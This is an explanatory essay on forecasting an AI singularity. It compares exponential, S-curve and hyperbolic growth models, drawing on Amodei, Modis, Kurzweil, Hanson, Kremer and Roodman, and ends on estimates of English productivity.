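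People might not notice when they cross into an AI singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares it to falling into a black hole. The traveller crosses the event horizon and is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, while "everything still seems the same as before". If he is right, the ordinariness of daily life is poor evidence about whether we have crossed. Astronomers can use a black hole's mass to calculate from a safe distance where its horizon lies, but nobody has a comparable measurement for AI.

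### Smooth need not mean gentle

In his essay, Altman was surprised at how normal the world still seemed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that this is "how exponentials work". He wrote that even when people are close to building something, the world doesn't become strange until they actually build it. He added that people hadn't yet learned to use the systems they already had, so those systems had not had their full effect.

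Mowshowitz mainly disputed Altman's inference that if growth is smooth, people will be able to manage it. Altman claimed that people can adapt to almost anything, and his evidence was that they have adapted before, for instance when jobs changed after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz replied that some changes are like decapitation, which nobody survives to adapt to. He also doubted that anyone can adapt to competing with a sufficiently more capable rival.

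He used chess as an example. Humans beat the machines at first but later lost to them. For a short period, a human and a machine working together could still beat a machine alone, but then the human partner stopped adding anything, even if the programs improved gradually throughout. A chart of the programs' strength would not show when this happened unless it also showed the strength of human players and mixed teams.

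Mowshowitz is right that a smooth curve does not guarantee a gentle outcome, though he has not shown that the outcome will be harsh. In the pond example, the lilies spread smoothly and the fish still die. Whether people can cope depends on how long their response takes compared with the doubling time, and on whether the damage can be repaired afterwards. Neither Altman nor Mowshowitz gives a figure for how quickly institutions can respond.

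### "Near the end of the exponential"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he was most surprised by how few people recognised how close that end was. He meant that AI was approaching a level he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", not that progress would stall. He described models progressing from the ability of a bright school pupil to that of a college student, then starting on doctoral and professional work.

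Patel asked why another observer shouldn't look at the same progress since 2012 and expect a human-like agent in 2035. Amodei gave a 90% chance that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years. He expected AI to write software from start to finish in one or two years unless something drastic intervened. He gave about a 5% chance to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. He was also still unsure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

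Amodei's threshold is clearer than Altman's. But "school pupil, college student, doctorate" is a ranking with no doubling time, so the crossing formula can't turn it into a date, and the 90% is his judgement. The route he described also differs from the one Kurzweil expected in 2006. Language models start from random connections and learn from trillions of words, without anyone having first worked out how the brain does it.

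Amodei did cite one exponential in measurable units, Anthropic's revenue. By his account it rose from nothing to 100 million dollars in 2023, to 1 billion in 2024 and to 9 or 10 billion in 2025. Revenue that grows tenfold a year doubles every 3.6 months. He said that this obviously couldn't go on forever, because "the GDP is only so large", and guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026. It could continue at that pace for at most about four more years, because by then Anthropic's revenue would have grown from 10 billion dollars to about 100 trillion, roughly the output of the whole world economy.

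Revenue growth varied widely in 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Have No Idea How Close the AI Bubble Is to Popping*, citing figures the *Financial Times* obtained, reports growth of 46% in the latest quarter, down from 145% in the quarter before. The old trend of tenfold growth a year works out to 78% a quarter, so growth was far above the trend in one quarter and far below it in the next. The newsletter takes the drop as a sign that the exponential is turning into an S-curve. Two quarters are too few to tell a break in the trend from an uneven year, but they differ enough that extrapolating from either would be reckless. The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* reports an earlier television interview in which Amodei said her colleagues had thought every year that the pace couldn't last. It had lasted, but she said this guaranteed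 nothing.

Her brother also distinguished two fast exponentials, one for what the models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. He told Patel that individual programmers and young start-ups take up a new tool many months before a large food company, which has to get it past its lawyers and arrange access for its staff. Thresholds for capability and for economic effects therefore lie on different curves, each with its own doubling time, and a forecast date for the first is little help in predicting when the food company will change how it works.

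## The case that growth levels off: S-curves and their ceilings

Amodei's remark that "the GDP is only so large" is a claim about a ceiling. Anything that keeps doubling must eventually reach a limit, so a forecaster needs to know how much growth is left. Theodore Modis, the physicist whose list of milestones Kurzweil used, argued that once a trend starts to look explosive, it can rise at most about fourteenfold more.

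In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) wrote that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. In his view, an exponential is only the early part of a natural law under which growth depends on both how much has already grown and how much room remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply faster as their numbers rise, then more slowly as the grass runs short, so their population follows an S-curve. Modis applies the same law to rumours, new products and technologies.

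Modis agreed that an exponential has no knee. But an S-curve has a ceiling and a midpoint that don't depend on how the chart is drawn, so he proposed expressing Kurzweil's knee as a share of the ceiling.

### How far an S-curve strays from its exponential

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, looked for the moment when an S-curve visibly leaves the exponential it started on. Let $p = x/K$ be the share of the ceiling $K$ that the quantity $x$ has reached so far. With early growth rate $g$ and midpoint $t_m$, the logistic formula gives $e^{g(t-t_m)} = p/(1-p)$, and the matching exponential is $E = Ke^{g(t-t_m)}$. So

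$$E = \frac{Kp}{1-p} = \frac{x}{1-p}, \qquad \frac{E-x}{x} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The exponential is 1% above the S-curve when the S-curve reaches 1% of its ceiling, 11% above it at 10%, and 100% above it at the midpoint. Modis judged that nobody could confuse the two curves once the gap reached 15%. That happens when the S-curve is at 13% of its ceiling and still has seven- to eightfold growth ahead.

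He describes the gap as a fraction of the final ceiling, but the numbers in his table are fractions of the current value. As a fraction of the ceiling, the gap at that point is under 2%. It would reach 15% only when the S-curve was 32% complete, with a threefold rise left. The error is only in his description, so his 13% figure is still correct.

A bigger difficulty is that only someone who already knows the matching exponential can see the gap. A forecaster has to fit an exponential to the data, and fitting adjusts the curve to match them, which makes the gap harder to see. Modis's own example is total US oil production since 1859. He found that an exponential fitted the record about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when the country had already produced around 20% of his projected total.

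### Why should impact begin at a tenth of the ceiling?

Modis then defined the knee a second way, as the moment when growth begins to have a very serious impact on society. He called this definition subjective but argued that the moment can't come before growth reaches about 10% of its ceiling, because until then the process is as vulnerable as a seedling that a rabbit can eat. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, therefore put the knee between 10% and 13% of the ceiling, which leaves a seven- to tenfold rise to the ceiling. He added that he knew of no growth process for which such a rise would be a particular concern.

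He supported the rule with three cases, and his estimates for them changed between the review and the 2012 chapter.

| Case | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2006 | Same, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| US oil, cumulative production | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per Intel chip | 3% | 12.5% |
| World population | 28% or 8% | 8% |

In 2006 the range was 3% to 28%, and Modis allowed for a rise of up to a hundredfold after the knee. By 2012 the range had narrowed to between 7% and 13%, which is where the fourteenfold limit comes from. Most of the narrowing came from his own choices about dates. In 2006 he thought the population explosion began around 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people, and in 2012 he left that date out.

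Modis calculated the chip figures from an assumed ceiling rather than an observed knee, so they can't show where knees fall. He accepted Kurzweil's statement that chips were approaching their knee, then counted the doublings that engineers thought were left. Five doublings are a 32-fold rise, which puts chips at about 3% of their ceiling, and three are an eightfold rise, which puts them at 12.5%.

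The seedling comparison also undermines his argument. A rabbit can reach perhaps half a metre, which is 10% of the height of a five-metre apple tree and 0.5% of the height of a hundred-metre redwood. Either seedling is safe once it outgrows the rabbit's reach, however tall the tree will become. Social impact also depends on a threshold outside the curve. Most people would be alarmed by an infection that had reached 7% of a population and had a fourteenfold rise ahead, because it would reach nearly everyone.

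Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, made this point in a comment printed with the chapter. He wrote that the critical question is what level of computing and software would produce superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it.

### How Modis's forecasts turned out

Modis's best result is a forecast of AIDS deaths, made before the outcome was known. He fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988, when some forecasts were catastrophic, and concluded that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, with the growth almost complete by 1994. Data for the next decade followed his curve to its ceiling around 1995, and then deaths fell as treatment improved. Modis's explanation was that American society had limited the disease through "subconscious collective concern", but the curve's good fit is not evidence for this.

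His internet forecasts were badly wrong. In the 2012 chapter he declared that the internet rush was over. He wrote that the share of Americans online had reached its ceiling at 72%, and that the share in the European Union would not rise much above 67%. He expected the share in the rest of the world to climb from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years.

Modis suspected that Europeans would settle for less internet than Americans because European society admits less change, and noted that Europeans had fewer cars and had never gone to the moon. Trading Economics' *Last Internet Use* (2026), which republishes official European data, puts internet use in the European Union at 67% in 2010. By 2025 it had reached 94%, according to Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026). In Denmark, 99.7% of people now use the internet.

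The forecast for the rest of the world was further off. According to *Statistics* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, 60% of the world's population was online in 2020. Even if that included everyone in the United States and the European Union, more than half of the rest of the world was online too. Modis had also expected about a decade of slow growth before a new S-curve began. Instead, the share of the world's population online rose from 25% in 2009 to 50% in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026).

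Mobile phones probably explain much of Modis's error. He thought poorer countries would first need better infrastructure, education and nourishment. But IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports that 97% of people now live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. The share of people online worldwide has risen to 76%, and only the poorest countries, at 32%, are still near his ceiling. In Africa as a whole the share was 36% in 2025, according to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025). Modis was right that the number of users would follow some kind of S-curve, since a share of the population can't pass 100%, but he put the ceiling far too low.

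He made a similar mistake with chips. In 2012 he predicted that transistor counts would double at most three more times. Intel's Poulson processor, which he cited as a sign of the slowdown, had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was around 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion. The comparison is not quite fair, because the M3 Max includes graphics circuits that Poulson lacked, but the gap is too wide for this difference to make his forecast right. Growth did slow somewhat. Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, cites a former Intel chief executive who put the doubling time in 2015 at closer to two and a half years than two.

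Modis found that an S-curve fitted the record of American GDP about three times better than an exponential, and forecast that growth would slow progressively from 2013. The better fit proves little, because an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best S-curve can never fit worse. Any past slowdown will make the S-curve fit better than the exponential, even if growth dropped once and then held steady at the lower rate. If growth was 2% a year at the midpoint in 2013, it would fall to about 1.5% by 2026 on his S-curve. Growth has averaged a little over 2% since 2013, with no steady decline. His curve also implies that output will never exceed twice its 2013 level, which nobody can check for decades.

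He also extended his list of milestones using two formulas. The first made the change per milestone grow exponentially from each milestone to the next. It predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022, which did not happen. The second, an S-curve, predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. The first formula describes hyperbolic growth, because the gaps between its milestones shrink towards zero at a finite date, so its failure doesn't favour an S-curve over ordinary exponential growth.

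### Different ceilings, the same early data

Modis's forecasts were hard to get right because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. The formulas above can be rearranged to give the S-curve in terms of its matching exponential:

$$x = \frac{E}{1+E/K}.$$

While $E$ is small compared with $K$, the ceiling barely affects the result. Suppose two quantities start on the same exponential, which equals 1 in year 0 and doubles every year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000.

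| Year | Value with ceiling 100 | Value with ceiling 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 3.85 | 3.98 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 14% |
| 6 | 39.0 | 60.2 | 54% |
| 8 | 71.9 | 204 | 183% |
| 10 | 91.1 | 506 | 455% |

If the measurements are accurate only to within 10%, nobody can tell these curves apart until the lower one has reached about a tenth of its ceiling, which is roughly where Modis puts the knee. In practice it takes longer, because the forecaster must estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate hides much of the difference.

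Modis had studied this problem. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how uncertain the results were. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives an example in which the data cover about half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. The estimated ceiling is then accurate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. But a quantity halfway to its ceiling can double only once more, so a forecaster gets a good estimate of the ceiling when most of the doublings are over.

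He also warned that fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low, because they flatten the curve as early as the data allow. To compensate, he ran several fits and kept the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. When he updated his AIDS curve a decade later, he also found that some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

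The estimated ceiling for world population depends heavily on the period the data covers. Using data from the twentieth century, Modis got a ceiling of about 9 billion people. With data from the time of Christ to 2000, he got 1,750 billion, nearly 200 times as many, to be reached around 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. He wrote that the longer curve was 23% complete, but the 6 billion people alive in 2000 were only 0.3% of 1,750 billion.

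He thought the two results were compatible, since other S-curves might follow the present one. But if the higher ceiling is real, the curve had covered less than half a percent of its height at a time when people were already talking about a population explosion. That would contradict his rule that growth can't matter much before the curve reaches 10%.

A forecaster must also decide what to plot. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. The first implies that quarterly revenue will level off and stay there, while the second implies that it will peak and then fall, as sales of a fashionable product do. In 2007 he preferred the second and thought that Microsoft might be about halfway through its growth, unless it became a different "species". Its revenue has since grown several-fold. Microsoft may have become a different species, but the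 forecast is very hard to refute if anyone can invoke that exception afterwards.

### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil answered Modis in a comment printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He complained that Modis was using Kurzweil's own point against him, because Kurzweil's book discusses the succession of S-curves in five places. He wrote that the measure that matters is calculations per second per dollar, which had kept growing through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

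Transistors per chip belong to one of the five, so a limit on them would not limit computing. He wrote that the number of internet users was also the wrong measure, because the number of people doing anything will saturate. He dismissed GDP, population and AIDS as irrelevant because they are not information technologies.

This deals with most of Modis's cases, but it narrows what Kurzweil can claim. His book charts American GDP as an exponential, and in 2006 he used the number of connected computers to show Kelly the effects of smooth growth. If only measures such as calculations per dollar can be relied on to keep growing, the claim that other curves will do so needs separate evidence.

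Modis replied to the general idea of succession by arguing that growth slows between one S-curve and the next, and that the whole series has its own ceiling. Scientists discovered the stable chemical elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, he wrote, the waves together trace a larger S-curve.

According to Modis, the individual waves last longest near the middle of the larger curve and get shorter towards either end. He thought this would let an outsider judge how far a technology had progressed. For example, a worker loading a computer maker's boxes onto trucks might notice the product names changing three times as often as before, and conclude that the technology was about 87% exhausted.

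But his table is symmetrical, so product lives are 30% as long as the longest one both when the larger curve is 13% complete and when it is 87% complete. Telling the two stages apart requires knowing that the longest product life is already in the past, which amounts to knowing that the midpoint has passed. Kurzweil could interpret the same rapid turnover as acceleration.

In 2006 Modis also tried to explain why calculations per dollar had grown so fast. He treated the measure as a ratio between performance, which rises along one S-curve, and cost, which falls along another. He was right that such a ratio need not be a double exponential. But it need not level off either. If cost follows a downward S-curve towards zero,

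$$C = \frac{C_0}{1+e^{h(t-s)}}, \qquad \frac{1}{C} = \frac{1+e^{h(t-s)}}{C_0},$$

where $h$ is the rate of the fall and $s$ its midpoint. Once the midpoint is well past, $1/C$ grows exponentially at the rate $h$ and has no ceiling. The amount of computing a dollar buys levels off only if there is a minimum cost above zero.

Kurzweil also accepts that computing has a ceiling, because it needs some matter and energy, but he estimated from the physics that price-performance could still improve by a factor of trillions. Modis expected the most powerful computers to speed up less than a hundredfold after 2045, to a limit of about $10^{25}$ operations per second, while Kurzweil forecast $10^{50}$. Modis got his figure by treating 2045 as the knee, although in the same review he had put the knee for chips in the present.

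### A bend without a date

Hartmann, who trained as a computational neuroscientist, argued in a 2023 essay that AI would level off near the limits of human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten, as it ran short of computing power, data and time for real-world experiments. In the discussion under the essay, Thomas Larsen agreed that the curve would be S-shaped but expected it to top out far above human level. He pointed to biological limits on the human brain, whose neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and which has to fit through the birth canal.

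Forecasters disagree about whether to include an S-curve when nobody knows where the ceiling is. Those in favor say that a plain exponential is certain to be wrong eventually, and that people who see one charted make bad decisions because the chart gives no sign that growth will end. A forecaster who guesses where growth will stop can at least check later how wrong the guess was.

Their opponents reply that a made-up ceiling adds false precision. People who draw an S-curve without good evidence tend to place the present near its midpoint. If growth is only 1% complete, their forecast will be much worse than a straight line on a log scale. Similarly, engineers treat a spring's pull as proportional to its stretch because the rule works well for small stretches, even though every spring eventually breaks.

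An exponential forecast overshoots its S-curve by the fraction $E/K$, where $E$ is the forecast value and $K$ is the ceiling. If the ceiling is at least twenty times the forecast value, leaving it out makes the forecast at most 5% too high. For a short forecast, the forecaster therefore only needs to show that the ceiling is far above the forecast range. For a longer one, a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the S-curve's midpoint by 3.3 doubling times, which is under seven years for a quantity that doubles every two years and 116 years for one that doubles every 35.

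In either case, the evidence about the ceiling has to come from something other than the curve itself. A census would have given Modis a better upper limit on internet users than his fitted S-curves did, because it counts everyone who could ever go online.

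## Whether the world economy's growth has been smooth

Modis fitted an S-curve to American output, while Kurzweil charted it as an exponential. A few decades of data can't show which was right, but estimates of world population and output go back thousands of years. If the economy had grown exponentially all along, those estimates would lie near a single straight line on a log scale.

### Two centuries of steady growth in America

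The best evidence for smooth growth comes from the United States. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study of 12,000 years of world output, puts the average growth of American output per person at 1.7% a year since 1820. Two centuries at that pace multiply income 29 times. For the period since 1870, economists usually quote a figure closer to 2%, which gives

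$$1.02^{150} \approx 19.5$$

between 1870 and 2020, or a little over four doublings of 35 years each.

In 1870 about half of American workers worked on farms, homes had no electric light, and nobody had yet made a telephone call. Today fewer than one in fifty American workers works on a farm. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2017), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”*, writes that our ancestors would barely recognise the rhythm of working life even in the oldest professions. These changes happened without any lasting jump in the growth rate, which supports Kurzweil's claim that smooth growth can transform the world.

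The steadiness applies only to output per person. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, according to Roodman. If output per person grew at its average pace in both decades, growth in total output fell from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%. On a log scale, the line for total output would therefore flatten over time, while the line for output per person would stay nearly straight.

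The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* argues from long-lived trends such as Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors per chip, that people should expect at least exponential growth. But for most of history, growth must have been slower than America's modern pace. Roodman cites estimates by the economist Angus Maddison that put world output per person at \$467 a year in the year 1, \$453 in 1000 and \$566 in 1500. He takes \$400 as the subsistence level. If income had been growing at 1.7% a year before 1500, it would have been below that level only about twenty years earlier.

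### The world's growth rate has risen

Population is the best available guide to total output before industrialization, because most people lived near subsistence and extra food mainly went to feeding a larger population. DeLong (1998) gives world population at ten dates, from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 6 billion at the end of the twentieth century, which is enough to calculate the growth rates between them.

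| Period | Population at start | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% | 2,500 years |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 570 years |
| 1 to 1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 million | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 million | 0.51% | 140 years |
| 1850 to 1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% | 85 years |
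| 1900 to 1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% | 105 years |
| 1950 to about 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% | 40 years |

On a log scale, this line turns upward after 1500. Growth did not speed up steadily before then, as it was slower in the first millennium AD than in the previous thousand years. Output growth has sped up even more than population growth because income per person has risen too. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

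A curve like this could come from a growth rate that jumped once or twice, from sectors that each grew at a constant rate, or from growth that makes further growth faster. These explanations lead to different forecasts.

### How a total can bend when none of its parts does

The earlier example of an industry that outgrows the rest of the economy has a general form. A slow sector of size $S$ grows at the continuous rate $g_1$, and a fast sector of size $F$ grows at $g_2$. The total is

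$$x(t) = S\,e^{g_1t} + F\,e^{g_2t}.$$

Its growth rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share. If $w$ is the fast sector's share,

$$\text{growth rate} = (1-w)\,g_1 + w\,g_2.$$

The sectors are equal when $S e^{g_1t} = F e^{g_2t}$, so the crossover comes at

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(S/F)}{g_2-g_1}.$$

If a slow sector of size 99 grows at 2% a year and a fast sector of size 1 grows at 40%, total growth is 2.4% at first. The fast sector adds so little that an economist might take its contribution for noise. The two sectors become equal in size after $\ln 99 / 0.38$, or about 12 years, when total growth has reached 21%.

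| Year | Slow sector | Fast sector | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 109 | 7 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 121 | 55 | 14% |
| 12.1 | 126 | 126 | 21% |
| 15 | 134 | 403 | 31% |
| 20 | 148 | 2,981 | 38% |

The fast sector's share follows an S-curve, and so does the total growth rate, which climbs from 2% towards a limit of 40%. The share rises from 10% to 90% in $2\ln 9/(g_2-g_1)$ years, which is 11.6 years here. A forecaster who had measured the two sectors separately in year 0 could have predicted when this bend would occur.

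But the prediction depends on the fast sector keeping its pace. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson writes that some process is often growing much faster than the economy, but that it almost always slows down once the size of the whole economy limits it. Very rarely, it keeps its pace and raises total growth to its own rate.

### Hanson's growth modes

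Hanson thinks this has happened only a few times in two million years. He took DeLong's series for world output, replaced the oldest population estimates with newer ones, and fitted sums of exponentials to the 54 data points. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, had an error of 10%.

He also tried a formula that blends two sectors instead of adding them:

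$$C(x,y) = \left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}.$$

With $a=1$ this is an ordinary sum. With a larger $a$, the sectors replace each other and the transition is sharper. When $a$ is close to zero, each sector depends on the other, so the slow one holds back the fast one for a long time. Using this formula, Hanson needed only three growth modes and got an error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, blend | Largest part from |
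|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson couldn't say what the unnamed mode was and suspected that it only served to make the change to industry gradual enough. In the blended version, which Hanson preferred, $a$ is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land. For the change to industry it is 0.094, which makes the transition very slow. By the same arithmetic as for the two sectors, industry's weight in the growth rate takes more than four centuries to go from 10% to 90%, from about 1800 to beyond 2200.

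Hanson suggests that science may have been growing quickly inside the old economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. He calls this evidence weak, but it illustrates the kind of small, fast process that a forecaster would have needed to notice.

Both versions can be tested on later data. When Hanson refitted them using only figures up to 1900, the four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the blend predicted 22-fold. It actually grew 37-fold. From 2000 to 2019, the sum implies growth by a factor of about 2.4 and the blend about 2.7. Output doubled, but that figure isn't directly comparable because DeLong's series includes an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. If that adjustment continued at the same pace, the actual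 factor would be 2.3. The sum was close in both tests, while the blend, which Hanson preferred, predicted too little growth in the first and too much in the second.

Hanson also projected a further growth mode. If it sped up growth by as much as earlier modes had, the blended model implied that it would begin within the next century and have a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the doubling time might be measured in days, and that the evidence suggested this only "weakly". The projection rests on only three past ratios, one of which compares the growth of hunting populations with the growth of animal brains.

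### Growth that speeds itself up

In Hanson's sum, the total never grows faster than the fastest-growing sector. Feedback can remove that limit. If an economy's size raises its growth rate, each increase in size makes it grow faster.

Even so, acceleration alone does not make growth reach infinity at a finite date. The computer scientist Ed Felten explains in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that exponential growth never does, whatever its rate. Money growing at 1% a year and computing power growing at 60% a year each take a fixed time to double, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. A literal singularity requires the doubling time to fall to zero, and Felten adds that even some faster-than-exponential growth doesn't produce one.

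Adding up the doubling times shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes one year, the next half a year, the next a third and the next a quarter. Each is shorter than the last, but

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots$$

grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. Kurzweil's double exponential behaves roughly like this. Hyperbolic growth does reach infinity, because its doubling times halve at every step.

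Feedback has a similar effect when the growth rate rises as a power of the level:

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^B.$$

With $B=0$ the growth is exponential. With $B>0$ each doubling of $y$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^B$, so the doubling times shrink by a constant factor. If the next doubling takes time $T$, infinity is only

$$T\left(1+2^{-B}+2^{-2B}+\dots\right) = \frac{T}{1-2^{-B}}$$

away. With $B=1$ this is $2T$, as in the hyperbolic curve $C/(t_c-t)$. If $B$ is slightly negative, growth slows down instead. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls this a "knife-edge" and objects that forecasts of explosive growth depend on which side of it the economy falls. Steady exponential growth is in an even tighter spot, since it needs $B$ to be exactly zero.

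Felten thought virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the essay's comments that human population had grown faster than that. Its growth rate rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave a reason for this. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population produces more inventions that everyone can share. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people instead of richer people. In a simple version of the model, land is fixed and income per person is proportional to $A/L^{\alpha}$, where $A$ is technology, $L$ is population and $\alpha$ measures how much crowding on the land reduces income. If income stays at subsistence, population has to grow at $1/\alpha$ times the rate of technology.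 If technology grows at a rate $bL$, because each person contributes ideas, then

$$\text{population growth rate} = \frac{b}{\alpha}\,L.$$

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so $B=1$. Kremer found support for this in world population figures going back a million years. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with each other, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single world curve.

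The exponent is less certain. Kremer's data up to 1960 gave $B=1.22$. In DeLong's figures, the average population in the last period was about 270 times that in the first, but the population grew only about 60 times as fast, which fits an exponent nearer 0.7.

Roodman estimated the exponent for world output by modelling history as a random path, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century changes the starting point for the next. Most earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated deviations from it as separate errors. Using data since 10,000 BC, he found $B=0.55$, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of world output would then raise the growth rate by about 46%. In his fitted model, output almost certainly becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Other choices of data gave median dates between 2041 and 2060.

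Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He thinks the result may point to a large further acceleration, or to a collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. Recent growth has been slower than the curve implies. Without random shocks, the growth rate on such a curve is $1/\left(B(t_c-t)\right)$. An infinity in 2047 therefore implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but growth since 2000 had averaged less than 4%.

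In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 1,000 to 2,000 years of population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but by 2020 the population was growing by only about 1% a year.

Tom Davidson suggests in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* that the feedback broke when higher output stopped leading to more people. He therefore finds it unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880. He later argued in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that AI could restore the feedback if machines can replace workers, because output can be turned into more machines.

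His explanation accounts for the end of the acceleration better than for the steadiness that followed. In many models with diminishing returns to research, steady growth requires a population that keeps growing exponentially. But American population growth fell to about a quarter of its earlier rate while growth in output per person barely changed. Roodman therefore finds the steady growth of the past two centuries more puzzling than the earlier acceleration, and doesn't rule out that it is temporary.

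### What the early figures can support

The evidence for a long acceleration depends on knowing how many people lived thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found very little support in newer archaeological data for the idea that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy before the Industrial Revolution. A one-off change around that time fitted the data at least as well.

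Christiano, who disagreed with much of the analysis, accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 were very unreliable. He noted that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration. DeLong's numbers support this. If 170 million people were alive in the year 1, population growth rises from 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years to 0.061% over the next fifteen centuries, but if the population was 1.5 times as large, at 255 million, growth falls from 0.042% to 0.034%.

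Errors that large are quite possible. Roodman reports that published estimates of past populations rarely differ by more than 30%, but only because many authors copied or adjusted each other's figures. One database he used gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for the year 1. To test his result, he lowered all the early output figures, then raised them all, by amounts that grew with their uncertainty. The median date of infinity stayed between 2043 and 2050. A consistent bias would therefore matter little to his forecast, but this doesn't test whether growth sped up before 1500, because that depends on errors that differ from one date to the next.

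Roodman replied in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether $B$ equals 1, although any positive $B$ leads to a singularity. He conceded that growth may have come in bursts. His model, fitted to data ending in 1700, gave a probability of only about 10% to output as high as the world reached in 1820. That is mild evidence of a jump, since an outcome with a 10% probability happens fairly often by chance.

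Christiano made a stronger argument for gradual acceleration. The figures after 1500 are the most reliable, and in DeLong's table the growth rate rises in every period from then until 1900. A model with three fixed growth rates and abrupt changes between them fits this badly, even though it has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola and so ought to fit better. Christiano suspected that apparent jumps happen when a small, fast-growing group becomes a large part of the world, as in the two-sector example. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson likewise describes growth as accelerating smoothly between 1600 and 1900.

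### When English productivity began to grow

England has better records than the world as a whole. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population to estimate productivity, meaning how much the country could produce with the same land and labour, from 1250 to 1870. In their simplest model,

$$\log(\text{wage}) = \text{constant} + \log(\text{productivity}) - \alpha\,\log(\text{population}).$$

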